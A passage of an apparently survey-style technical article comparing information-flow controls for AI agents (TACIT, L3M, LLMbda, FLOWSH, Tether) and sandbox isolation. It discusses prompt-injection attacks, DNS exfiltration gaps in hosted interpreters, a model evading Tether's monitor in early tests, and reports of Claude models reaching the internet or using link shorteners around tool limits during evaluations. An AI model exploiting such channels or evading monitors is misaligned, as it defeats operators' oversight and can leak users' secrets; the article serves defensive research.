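The checker could close this gap by treating the whole stack as sensitive when the program starts and removing that label from each slot as the program writes to it. This would be less strict than the verifier's old ban, since a program could still read leftover bytes as long as it didn't publish them. However, it could miss leftover bytes when a text-copying helper leaves part of a buffer unfilled, as the old ban probably did.

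A policy that allows the leaking tools' intended output could also allow their leaks. The monitoring policy marks data from applications' memory as sensitive, so BPFflow would reject bashreadline, whose purpose is to publish commands that it reads from the shell's memory. An administrator who wanted the tool would have to permit that flow, and the residue could then leak in the same record. filetop could also pass, because a policy that allows the file name can't specify that only the first few of the 4,096 copied bytes belong to it. These are inferences from the design, since Dimobi and colleagues don't report results for either tool.

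### TACIT and functions that cannot leak

BPFflow has to analyse bytecode from any author, but the operator of an agent can choose the language the agent writes in. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that has the agent write short programs in Scala 3. The compiler rejects any program that could leak data marked as classified.

In TACIT, a program can affect something outside itself only if it holds a capability, which is a value such as a file handle or permission to contact a network host. A Scala feature called capture checking records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that takes text and returns a number without using any capabilities has the type `String -> Int`. One that takes text, writes it to a file `f` and returns text has the type `String ->{f} String`. The first function is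 pure, meaning it can only compute a result.

When a program reads a file from a directory that the operator has marked as classified, TACIT returns the contents in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The agent doesn't have the permission needed to open the wrapper. The program can instead give the wrapper a function to apply to the contents, but the wrapper accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again.

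Suppose the agent needs the length of a classified summary and passes the wrapper a function that counts characters. The function uses no capabilities, so the compiler accepts it, and the result is a `Classified[Int]`. If the program prints the result, the user sees the number on a separate channel, while the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. If a planted instruction causes the agent to pass a function that writes the summary to the file `f` before returning it, the compiler finds `f` in the function's type and reports an error, so the program never runs.

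This design handles leaks through branches without tracking them. A pure function can test every bit of a secret, but it can change only its own result, which stays in the wrapper. The rule is also cruder than label tracking. The compiler rejects a function that writes "done" to a log after processing a classified document because the function uses the log file, even though the message reveals nothing about the document's contents.

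Many tasks people want an agent to do, such as summarizing a contract, require a language model to read the text. TACIT treats the agent's own model, typically a cloud service, as untrusted, so it lets a program send wrapped text to a second model that the operator trusts, perhaps one running locally. That model's answer also comes back wrapped. The agent can then get someone a summary of a document without exposing the document to its own model.

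Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have authority to see them. They ran all 131 trials twice on each of two models, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as ordinary text.

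| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in two of them and MiniMax in eight. The planted instructions never worked on Sonnet, with or without the wrapper, and worked on MiniMax in three of 120 trials. Odersky and colleagues designed the tests around the property that the compiler enforces, so a perfect score was expected. The tests still provide some evidence that the implementation has no obvious hole, and the protection was the same for a model that resists manipulation fairly well and for one that doesn't.

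The wrapper did not make the ordinary tasks harder. Sonnet did much better with it, but Odersky and colleagues suspect their setup caused this, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

They also measured whether writing typed Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with conventional tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without. Agents sometimes wrote programs that didn't compile, but on τ²-bench they had to retry at most 8% of their programs and usually succeeded within two attempts. These comparisons measure the effect of using Scala more than the effect of protecting secrets.

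A broader test used AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark covering banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel. Across two models, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. A planted hotel review recommended hotel B to a user who had asked for hotel A. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews in its answer, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues reasonably point out that the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. The case also shows the limit of TACIT's guarantee, which restricts what an agent can do with private data but doesn't stop an attacker's text from appearing in an answer.

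With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of AgentDojo's office tasks, compared with 81% for CaMeL, which tracks labels while the code runs. Odersky and colleagues nevertheless describe the two systems' success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks as comparable.

TACIT's guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, a library of about 1,000 lines, the software that runs the compiled code, and the second model if the operator uses one. Capture checking is still experimental. Its underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but the restricted version of Scala that agents must use does not yet. That version bans features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as forced type conversions.

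The guarantee doesn't cover some leaks. A function could reveal information about a secret through how long it takes to run, and Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent this. If the operator lets the agent start external programs, the type system can't control what those programs do. The wrapper protects only what the operator has put in a classified location, so a password in an ordinary project file would be unprotected.

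### Limiting authority without labelling data

A simpler design restricts what a program can do without labelling the data. *L3M* describes such a system, in which agents write their own tools in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Each tool, called a sealed program, requests permission through its type.

L3M makes three checks when it loads a sealed program. It first requires the file to be a single expression without any construct that could run code while Lean is still processing it. It then checks the type, which lists the kinds of access the program uses, such as reading files or contacting the network. A program that fetches a web page without listing network access fails this check. Finally, L3M offers the program to the agent as a tool only if the agent already has permission for everything on the list, so a new tool can't expand the agent's access.

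For example, the type of a program that counts unfinished items in source files lists only file reading, so a person can tell that the program sends nothing over the network. But if a program's type lists both file reading and network access, L3M doesn't restrict which of the files' contents it sends to a permitted host. *L3M* says that "bounded authority is not secrecy", because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. *L3M* leaves labels on data to future work. For now, an operator can give private files and network access to different agents.

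L3M's restrictions apply to a whole program, while TACIT can place tighter ones on part of it. Suppose an agent's program has to read confidential contracts and look up today's exchange rates. L3M would have to grant the whole program both kinds of access, and the program could then send a contract to the exchange-rate service if nothing else prevented it. TACIT can also grant both, but it requires the part of the program that handles the contracts to be pure, so that part can't use the network.

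Restricting an agent's authority can also reduce how many tasks it solves. *L3M* reports results on 37 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. Agents limited to actions that L3M could undo or had bounded in advance solved 27.0% of the tasks, compared with 41.7% when they also had an unreviewed shell. Without sealed programs, the limited agents solved 24.3%, or one task fewer. Claude Code with its permission checks turned off solved 59.5%, though part of its lead over L3M is because L3M is an untuned first version.

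L3M has machine-checked proofs for individual checks, including a proof that an accepted program directly names only approved functions. No proof covers the whole process of loading a malicious program. The developers support that process with tests and an argument based on the design.

### A proof that covers programs nobody has written yet

All of these checks inspect one program at a time. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language for agents, LLMbda, and proved in Lean that noninterference holds for every program written in it, including code that a model writes during a task. LLMbda's interpreter attaches labels to data and tracks them at run time, so it doesn't examine a program before running it.

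The proof makes no assumption about what the model writes, so it also covers a model that is following an attacker's instructions. This works because the conversation with the model has its own label. If a program puts a secret into the conversation, the conversation becomes secret, and any code the model writes in reply runs under that label. Everything the code computes is then secret too, and the interpreter blocks it from changing anything public.

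A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the usual comparison between two runs needs adjusting. Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of what an observer might see. Let μ₁ be those probabilities when the secret has one value, and μ₂ when it has another. Either set may add up to less than 1, because a run might never finish. The theorem guarantees that for some ω,

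μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₂(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x, with Σ ω(x) ≤ 1

Suppose a program prints "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4 for one secret, and the probabilities are swapped for another. Then ω would need to be at least 0.6 for each word, which adds up to 1.2, so the theorem rules this program out. Now suppose the program behaves the same way for the first secret, but for the second it prints "yes" with probability 0.6 and otherwise never finishes. Setting ω to 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" satisfies the condition, so the theorem permits this program, even though an observer who sees "no" learns which secret it was.

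The theorem therefore allows the familiar leaks through whether a program finishes, but it limits their size. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured as half the sum of |μ₁(x) − μ₂(x)|, can't exceed the average chance of not finishing. In the second example, the difference and the average chance are both 0.2. If a program always finishes, the two sets must be identical.

A second theorem concerns endorsement, the deliberate relabelling of untrusted data as trusted. An agent might need endorsement to act on a category it read in a stranger's email. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted data. Endorsement can still let an attacker influence what the agent does.

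The guarantee applies only to correctly labelled data. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as public and trusted, the opposite of BPFflow's default, so an operator who forgets to label a source gets no protection for it.

Garby and colleagues also built a working agent in the language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Agents usually repair their code by reading error messages, but those messages can carry untrusted data into the next attempt. Their agent therefore tests its code against a simulated bank until it works, and only then runs it on the benchmark's real account. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks without attacks. Across three models, two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo counts attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so this isn't a direct test of confidentiality.

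### Whether more checking means more to trust

Adding flow analysis might make a sandbox less safe overall, because each added check is more code that has to be right. The eBPF verifier is already complicated, and a bug in a checker can undo the guarantees that depend on it.

The best evidence for this worry comes from a project meant to keep the trusted part small. The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) is a research system that helps the verifier accept more safe programs. When the verifier can't establish that a memory access is safe, a solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, and the kernel only has to check the proof. Checking is much easier than searching, so BCF adds just one checker of about 5,000 lines to the trusted code. *Keel* reports 13 bugs in that checker:

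- One bug made it accept certain proof steps without checking them.
- Six were proof rules that could reach false conclusions.
- Four were missing checks on a rule's inputs.
- Two were memory errors in the checker's own code.

Some of these bugs can cause the kernel to accept an unsafe program on the basis of a forged proof. The unchecked steps were fairly common, making up 7.2% of the steps in proofs for 361 real program files. BCF exists only as patches to a test version of Linux 6.19, so the bugs don't affect ordinary machines.

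The verifier accounts for a small share of known eBPF vulnerabilities, but that may partly reflect where people have looked. Chen and colleagues found that current testing tools are generally better at finding certain runtime failures than failures in the verifier. Researchers found the BCF bugs only when they tried to prove the checker correct.

Those researchers then wrote a replacement, also called Keel, with machine-checked proofs. Keel accepts only valid proofs, never corrupts memory, and uses time and memory proportional to the size of its input. It reached the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files in their tests, rejected the forged proofs, and ran 1.3 times as fast. So a trusted checker can grow without becoming less reliable, but proving it correct takes considerable work. Keel has about 6,600 lines of C, and its two largest proofs total about 65,000 lines. Operators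 must still trust the part of the verifier that generates the conditions to be proved, the C compiler, and the researchers' formal model of how C behaves.

The harm a bug in a checker can do also depends on what the checker can decide. BCF's checker can overturn a rejection, so an error in it can admit a program that the verifier had refused. A flow check like BPFflow's can only reject more programs. If it misses a leak, the kernel is no less safe than it was without the check, although the administrator may trust the program too much. This argument is strongest when the check runs outside the kernel, as the BPFflow prototype does, because a memory error in kernel code is dangerous whatever the code is for.

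A compiler bug would be more serious for TACIT, since its compiler is the main thing keeping an agent's code away from secrets. Such a bug could let a program do anything that the surrounding system permits. Odersky and colleagues recommend running TACIT inside an ordinary sandbox as a second layer, which would limit the damage.

Proofs about a checker also can't fix a policy that omits a source of sensitive data. Even with a proof as thorough as Keel's, BPFflow would keep accepting programs that publish residue until someone labelled the unwritten stack as sensitive.

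## Tracking information flow while the code runs

BPFflow and TACIT need code in a form that a checker can analyse, either eBPF bytecode or a restricted version of Scala. Most agents instead work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands on Linux, and use it to start Python scripts, compilers and any other tools on the machine. An operator can check information flow in that kind of work by tracking what each command reads and sends as it runs.

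### Why shell commands are hard to check in advance

The Linux updater for Steam, a games platform, once wiped some users' files. The script worked out the name of its own folder and, 342 lines later, deleted everything in that folder. If a user started the script from inside the folder, the name came out empty, and the delete command applied to every file the user had permission to change. The text of the command was the same whether or not the name was empty.

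Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, give three reasons shell scripts are hard to analyse. The shell fills in parts of a command, such as file names, as it runs. The result depends on the state of the machine, for instance on whether a folder exists. The commands are separate programs written in many languages, and a checker for shell scripts can't look inside them. Lazarek and colleagues propose checking as much as possible in advance and monitoring the rest at run time.

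Checking in advance can still find many mistakes. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, which simulates a script on unknown inputs using short descriptions of what common commands do. It found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the fixed versions. These results depend on assuming that nobody is trying to cause harm. Almost any delete command could be dangerous with a malicious input, so a tool that considered such inputs would warn about most of them. SaSh looks for lost data and failing commands, not leaks. It would help catch an agent's mistakes but wouldn't help much against code that an attacker has influenced.

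Checking policies when the agent calls a tool doesn't solve the problem either. FIDES and CaMeL, which Zhou and Zhang group together as systems that track labels through an agent's work, both do this. It works well when each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email, but a shell can do almost anything.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how much such checks miss by replaying 114 recorded violations of rules from real software projects. Three kinds of check on tool calls, including FIDES, detected between 34% and 40% of the violations. Their own system, ActPlane, which uses eBPF to track labels inside the kernel, detected 77.2%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts or behind commands that looked harmless. Many of the rules concerned practices like running tests before saving a change, so the experiment is better evidence about coverage than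 about secrecy.

### One command in FLOWSH

FLOWSH, the agent shell whose labels list permitted readers, does not try to predict what a command will do. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare a published paper with a confidential design document. The agent writes one command that reads both files, saves a comparison, then looks something up on a public website.

A label in FLOWSH records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. The design document is trusted, and only the research team may read it. The paper came from the web, so it is untrusted, but anyone may read it.

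FLOWSH starts the command in a new sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context, which covers everything the model has read so far. Here that label is trusted and public. An eBPF program then records each file that the command opens, and FLOWSH joins that file's label to the command's. The design document changes the label to "trusted, research team", and the paper changes it to "untrusted, research team". By the end, the command's label is

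ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(f₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(fₙ) ⊔ ℓ(e₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(eₘ)

where ⊔ is the join from the label lattice, f₁ to fₙ are the files the command opened, and e₁ to eₘ are the network addresses it contacted. The arguments term covers data that the agent passed to the command without reading it.

The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. When the command tries to contact the website, the proxy holds the request until FLOWSH has processed every file access so far. FLOWSH treats even a request to fetch a page as sending data, because the page's address can contain a secret. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the policy allows a request if everything the command has read is trusted, or if the destination is one of the permitted readers. Neither is true here, so the proxy refuses the request and the command continues without a response. The agent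 learns which address FLOWSH blocked and can ask the user to approve a second attempt.

Files are easier to handle because FLOWSH can undo changes to them. The comparison goes into a temporary layer over the real file system, and FLOWSH checks it after the command ends. The policy allows untrusted data in an ordinary file in the working folder, so FLOWSH makes the change permanent. If the command had also changed a protected file, such as a script that runs whenever a shell starts, FLOWSH would have asked the user to accept or reject all the changes together, since keeping only some could leave the files inconsistent.

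Finally, FLOWSH stores the command's label in the file system with the saved comparison. A command that later reads the comparison inherits the restriction, even if the agent has started a new conversation.

The policy's exception for trusted data lets a command that has read nothing untrusted send confidential data anywhere, on the reasoning that no outsider could have planted the instruction to send it. But a careless program can leak data without an outsider's instruction. If the payroll program worked only from trusted files, this policy would let it send Ana's pay grades to Ben's room-booking system. Kim and colleagues point out that an operator can remove the exception to catch the model's own mistakes, though this would mean more approval requests and fewer finished tasks. They did not test that stricter policy.

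### What FLOWSH achieved in tests

Kim and colleagues ran FLOWSH on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and on 17 knowledge-work tasks of their own, such as scheduling meetings and sorting bug reports. They also built 19 prompt-injection cases from the knowledge-work tasks. They ran everything three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol.

In one setting, a simulated user answered approval requests without mistakes. In the other, nobody was available, so FLOWSH blocked anything that needed approval. The table gives figures for knowledge work first, then Terminal-Bench.

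| Sandbox | Approvals per completed task | Completed, with approver | Completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 6.7 / 9.7 | 96.1% / 77.5% | 94.1% / 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard | 5.7 / 10.0 | 76.5% / 64.4% | 76.5% / 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict | 0 / 0 | 47.1% / 1.9% | 47.1% / 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| FLOWSH | 1.2 / 0.4 | 88.2% / 67.8% | 58.8% / 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

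Compared with the permissive sandbox, FLOWSH reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on knowledge work and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, but task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. The permissive sandbox is a weak baseline for approvals because in this setting it required approval before every shell command, including those that only read files.

Labels probably caused little of the loss on Terminal-Bench. FLOWSH completed 26 fewer runs than the permissive sandbox. It stops every process when its command ends, and 21 of its failures were on tasks that needed a program to keep running in the background.

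In the attack test, Kim and colleagues gave the attacker full control of the model's output once planted text reached the model, so the result doesn't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists manipulation. However, the attacker tried to send private data out in only eight of the 19 cases, and tried to overwrite protected files in the others.

Without an approver, the completion rate on knowledge work fell from 88.2% to 58.8%. FLOWSH finished all 18 runs of tasks that used only trusted data, but only 6 of 27 runs of tasks that combined untrusted data with confidential data. Leaks are most likely in these combined tasks, which are common in office work, where an agent might read a stranger's email alongside the user's calendar. For such tasks, FLOWSH mostly identifies when a person has to decide.

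A person asked to approve a request may decide badly. According to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite, users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and become less attentive as they see more of them. FLOWSH should help, because its first request concerned the attack itself in 39 of 45 attack runs. But the simulated user always gave the right answer, and nobody has tested whether real users would.

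### Tether and the report that became sensitive

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and keeps the results only if a policy allows them. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. For example, if a process reads one file and then writes to another, Tether treats this as a copy. A policy written in Lean then allows or refuses each action.

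In the main example, a company's server inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent is allowed to upload public files to an outside website. It uploads the report, overwrites the report with the inventory, and then tries to upload the file again with the same command.

If σ(x) is the label of file x, the rule for uploads and the update for copies are

upload(x) is allowed only if σ(x) ⊑ Public

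copy(x, y) sets σ(y) to σ(x) ⊔ loc(y)

The symbol ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". The label of the folder that contains y is written loc(y), and here it is Public. The copy therefore gives the report the label Sensitive ⊔ Public, which is Sensitive.

| Step | Action | Inventory's label afterwards | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Sensitive | Public | none |
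| 1 | upload the report | Sensitive | Public | allowed |
| 2 | copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | allowed |
| 3 | upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive | refused |

A fixed list of permitted files and websites can't produce this result, because steps 1 and 3 involve the same file and the same website. A rule based on a log of past commands could, but it has to describe the route the data took. If the agent first copied the inventory to a temporary file, the operator would need a second rule for routes with two copies, and then a third for routes with three. Tether needs only one rule, because each copy keeps the label.

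Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context. Step 2 leaves this label unchanged because the model never saw the inventory. If the agent had printed the inventory instead of copying it, Tether would have marked the context as sensitive. The full policy checks that label too, so it would have blocked the upload of even a harmless report, since the model might have written part of the inventory into it.

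### What Tether's detection rate covers

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attack runs. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%) on MonitoringBenchHonest and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) on LinuxArena.

A run was in scope only if every action ran in the foreground and Tether could record it and had a model of its effect. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as writing harmful code into a file that the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues report that, of the out-of-scope runs they could still replay, 28.2% on the first benchmark and 22.1% on the second would require judging content,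 which no monitor of this kind can do.

The perfect score therefore means that Tether stopped the attacks it could represent. The false-alarm rates may also underestimate those on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. However, 50 of the 74 false alarms were unrequested edits to protected files, which many operators would want to block.

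A 5% false-alarm rate could still be a nuisance. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would raise about 50 false alarms for each attack it caught.

For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's Auto Mode on the same runs. In this mode, a language model reviews each command. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave the model Tether's policy, false alarms fell to 3.5%, but detection also fell to 89.2%. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

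### How run-time tracking compares with checks before execution

Run-time tracking's greatest advantage for agents is that it works with ordinary tools. FLOWSH can run a Python script, a compiler and a PDF converter in one command without analysing any of them, while TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover such external programs. But FLOWSH and Tether also have gaps in coverage. For example, FLOWSH doesn't support some kinds of network traffic, and Tether blocks programs that exchange data through shared memory.

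The drawback of this coverage is that the labels are coarse. FLOWSH gives each file and each command a single label, and counts opening a file as reading all of it. Suppose staff numbers and pay grades are in the same file, and only Ana may read that file. Under a strict rule about readers, FLOWSH would stop the payroll program from sending Ben even a correct record, which contains a staff number but no pay grade. BPFflow tracks individual fields and registers, so a check like BPFflow's could pass the correct program and reject the faulty one.

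Coarse labels also spread. If an agent searches a project folder for a word, the search opens every file, including any secret ones, and Tether treats the agent as having read them. Searches like this caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. By default, ActPlane's labels only accumulate, so a long session can become more and more restricted. Tether avoids some of this by tracking each process separately and replacing a file's label when the agent copies something else over it. FLOWSH keeps the old label and adds the new one, so a file that once held secrets stays restricted.

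A check before execution rejects the program before it has done anything, and the agent can rewrite it. A run-time monitor may refuse a request when the program is half finished, but it only has to refuse flows that actually occur, and it can request a person's approval for a specific one. An approval in FLOWSH is a form of declassification, and BPFflow has no way to make such an exception.

Neither FLOWSH nor Tether offers the noninterference guarantee of a full static check, because a monitor that follows one run can miss leaks through paths the run did not take. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they have machine-checked proofs about their policy, for instance that no permitted series of actions sends secret data to an outside address. The proofs assume that Tether has translated the system calls correctly. A language model trying to get around the monitor succeeded in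 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of fixes to the translation.

A run-time monitor also slows every command, whereas BPFflow's check takes time only when a program loads. Each shell command took between 412 and 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH, compared with 61 to 78 in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Zheng and colleagues report smaller slowdowns for ActPlane, of 1.9% on an agent's recorded work and up to 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel. ActPlane keeps its labels in kernel memory and doesn't hold file changes back for approval, which probably explains most of the difference. An agent usually waits far longer for its model than for its shell, so even half a second per command may be acceptable.

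All three monitors depend on the kernel. FLOWSH and ActPlane are partly eBPF programs, so they rely on the verifier and the rest of eBPF. Code that took control of the kernel could switch the monitor off or feed it false records. TACIT relies mainly on its compiler, but an operator who adds the recommended outer sandbox usually trusts a kernel too.

### Whether a monitor would notice residue

These monitors record which files a process opens and where it sends data. They don't look at the process's memory, so they can't distinguish a record with clean padding from one that carries leftover data. Whether they stop the leak depends on where the leftover data came from. Nobody seems to have tested this, but we can partly infer it from the monitors' designs.

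Sometimes the data came from a file that the same process read earlier. A script might load the payroll file, finish with it, and later send out a partly filled record that still contains a few salaries. FLOWSH would have added the payroll file's label when the script opened the file, and that label applies to everything the script sends afterwards. Coarse labels help here because, with the exception for trusted data turned off, FLOWSH would refuse the request without having to find the salaries in it. BPFflow would probably miss the equivalent leak in an eBPF program.

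Residue can also come from sources that no monitor labels. A kernel flaw might copy old kernel data into a process, or a graphics processor might expose another user's working memory to it. Because the process hasn't opened a file, its label doesn't change, and the monitor treats the leaked data as no more secret than the rest of the process's data.

A tool like bashreadline is an intermediate case, because code inside FLOWSH's sandbox lacks the privileges to load it, but an administrator might run it outside the sandbox and save its records to a log. If an agent then read the log, the result would depend on the default label for unlabelled files. In their tests, Kim and colleagues treated such files as untrusted and readable only by the user, so FLOWSH would stop the agent from sending the log's contents to an outside address without approval. Tether's test policy treated them as public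 and trusted, so it would let the kernel addresses through.

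## Whether isolation makes information-flow checks unnecessary

BPFflow, TACIT, FLOWSH and Tether all let code handle secrets but restrict where the secrets can go. An operator could instead give the code no secrets, or no way to send anything out. If either condition holds completely, there are no leaks for an information-flow check to catch.

### The argument for isolation

The argument follows from the definition of noninterference, which compares the outputs of two runs that differ only in their secrets. Secrets can't make the outputs differ if the sandbox contains none, and both outputs are empty if the sandbox sends the observer nothing.

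Neither half of the argument depends on the program, so isolation works as well on code an attacker has steered as on code with an honest mistake, and it also stops leaks through branches. The operator doesn't have to label data or restrict the agent to a language that a checker can analyse.

Both conditions are stricter than they sound. "No secrets" must cover everything the code can fetch, as well as the files already in the sandbox. If the disk is empty but the sandbox holds a password for the company's storage, the code can reach whatever that password unlocks. The sandbox must also contain nothing left over from an earlier user. "No way out" must cover all network traffic, any storage that outsiders can read, and covert channels if an outsider can observe the machine's timing.

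Data can also leave a sandbox through the result the code returns. Suppose Ana's agent runs the payroll program in a container with no network access. The program returns full staff records to the model, which then sends them to Ben's room-booking system through a separate tool. Ben now has the pay grades, even though the container worked as intended. Isolating the code is therefore enough only if the result goes to people who are allowed to see everything the code read, or if the agent that receives the result is isolated too. Otherwise the operator has to limit what the result can contain, for example to one of a few fixed answers.

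Many tasks meet these conditions. An agent might test an open-source library, or analyse one user's spreadsheet and show the answer only to that user. In either case, a flow check would add little if the isolation works as described.

### Hosted interpreters with an open exit

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs agent-written code in small virtual machines. According to the security company BeyondTrust (2026), AWS originally advertised one of its network settings, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, BeyondTrust told AWS that code in this mode could still make name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numeric address. These lookups travel outside the sandbox, so they can carry information out.

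AWS reproduced the problem within three days and deployed a fix on November 1. Later that month it told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a better one. In December it decided to leave lookups open and change the documentation instead. It said publicly that the service was operating as expected, because code in Sandbox mode needs lookups to reach Amazon's storage service, S3. AWS had nevertheless scored the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

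BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026. AWS closed the gap on April 15, about seven and a half months after the first report, and BeyondTrust updated its article to say that data could no longer leave this way. In *Resource management*, AWS now describes Sandbox mode as having only "limited external network access." AWS also offers customers an automatic check for private networking, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails both interpreters in Sandbox mode and those with full internet access.

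The sandbox could also have had access to secrets. An interpreter gets its access to a customer's AWS data from a role, a set of permissions that the customer assigns. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit allowed an interpreter to read all of the account's S3 storage and every password in its secrets manager. An operator who used that role and trusted the original description would have had a sandbox with access to many secrets and an unmonitored way to send them out.

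The environment where ChatGPT runs code had the same gap. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the environment blocked direct internet connections but allowed name lookups. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the gap maliciously.

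The mistaken belief that ChatGPT's code environment was isolated also weakened another safeguard. ChatGPT normally asks for the user's approval before it sends data to an outside service. But according to Check Point Research, the model treated the code environment as unable to send data out, so it did not class a transfer from there as needing approval.

These cases are a reason not to rely on a vendor's description of isolation, but they are weaker evidence for information-flow checks. Both companies fixed the isolation itself. A monitor that inspects data at known exits would probably have missed an exit that the sandbox's designers overlooked or thought harmless. A design like TACIT's might have done better, because it forbids code that handles classified data from having any outside effect, so nobody has to list the exits.

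The code did not have to break out of its virtual machine or container in either case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a similar pattern from a search of recent evaluations of unreleased models. In tests run inside Anthropic's sandbox tools, the search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

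Such mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations should have run without internet access. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of these evaluations, found some in which Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all of the evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April.

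Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists four kinds of milder incidents, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact, but according to Rijo, it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. The tools had already blocked every case in the report.

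This decision somewhat supports the isolation argument, because Anthropic had monitoring that worked on the known cases and still preferred to disconnect the tests until it knew more. But the incidents mostly concerned unwanted actions rather than leaked secrets, and a company can interrupt its own tests more easily than a service that customers depend on. Anthropic also gave some evaluations internet access deliberately, to grade Claude on real-world tasks, and those tests are less realistic without it.

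### What a list of permitted addresses cannot tell

After AWS closed the gap in name lookups, Sandbox mode still allowed one intended outside connection, to S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that this connection reached other AWS customers' storage as well as the operator's. Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS designed the service to reach S3 and can't know which storage a customer's code needs. Sonrai recommends VPC mode, a more configurable AWS network setting that lets the operator restrict the code to named storage areas.

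A narrower list of permitted addresses helps when one address serves many owners. Operators can also add other controls. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, combines a list of permitted domain names with limits on the type of connection and a log of network activity. It warns that filtering by domain name alone leaves a gap.

Even a perfect allowlist doesn't control what a program sends to approved destinations. Suppose the payroll program may contact a weather service that identifies towns by number. On one run, it requests the forecast for town 9 because the office is there. On another, it requests the forecast for town 9 because an employee's pay grade is 9, and whoever operates the service learns the grade. The two requests go to the same address and are identical byte for byte, so an allowlist can't block one and allow the other.

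A filter that reads each request can't distinguish them either. Filters work best on secrets with a recognizable form, such as passwords. L3M, the system in which agents write their own tools in Lean, removes strings that look like credentials from the text its tools return, but the paper *L3M* makes no security claim for this filter. L3M can also have a second model review risky actions. That reviewer relies partly on the agent's stated reason, which may omit where a value came from.

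The two requests differ in where the number came from. An information-flow check can distinguish them if it labels individual values, but FLOWSH's coarser labels would treat them alike.

### What flow policies cost

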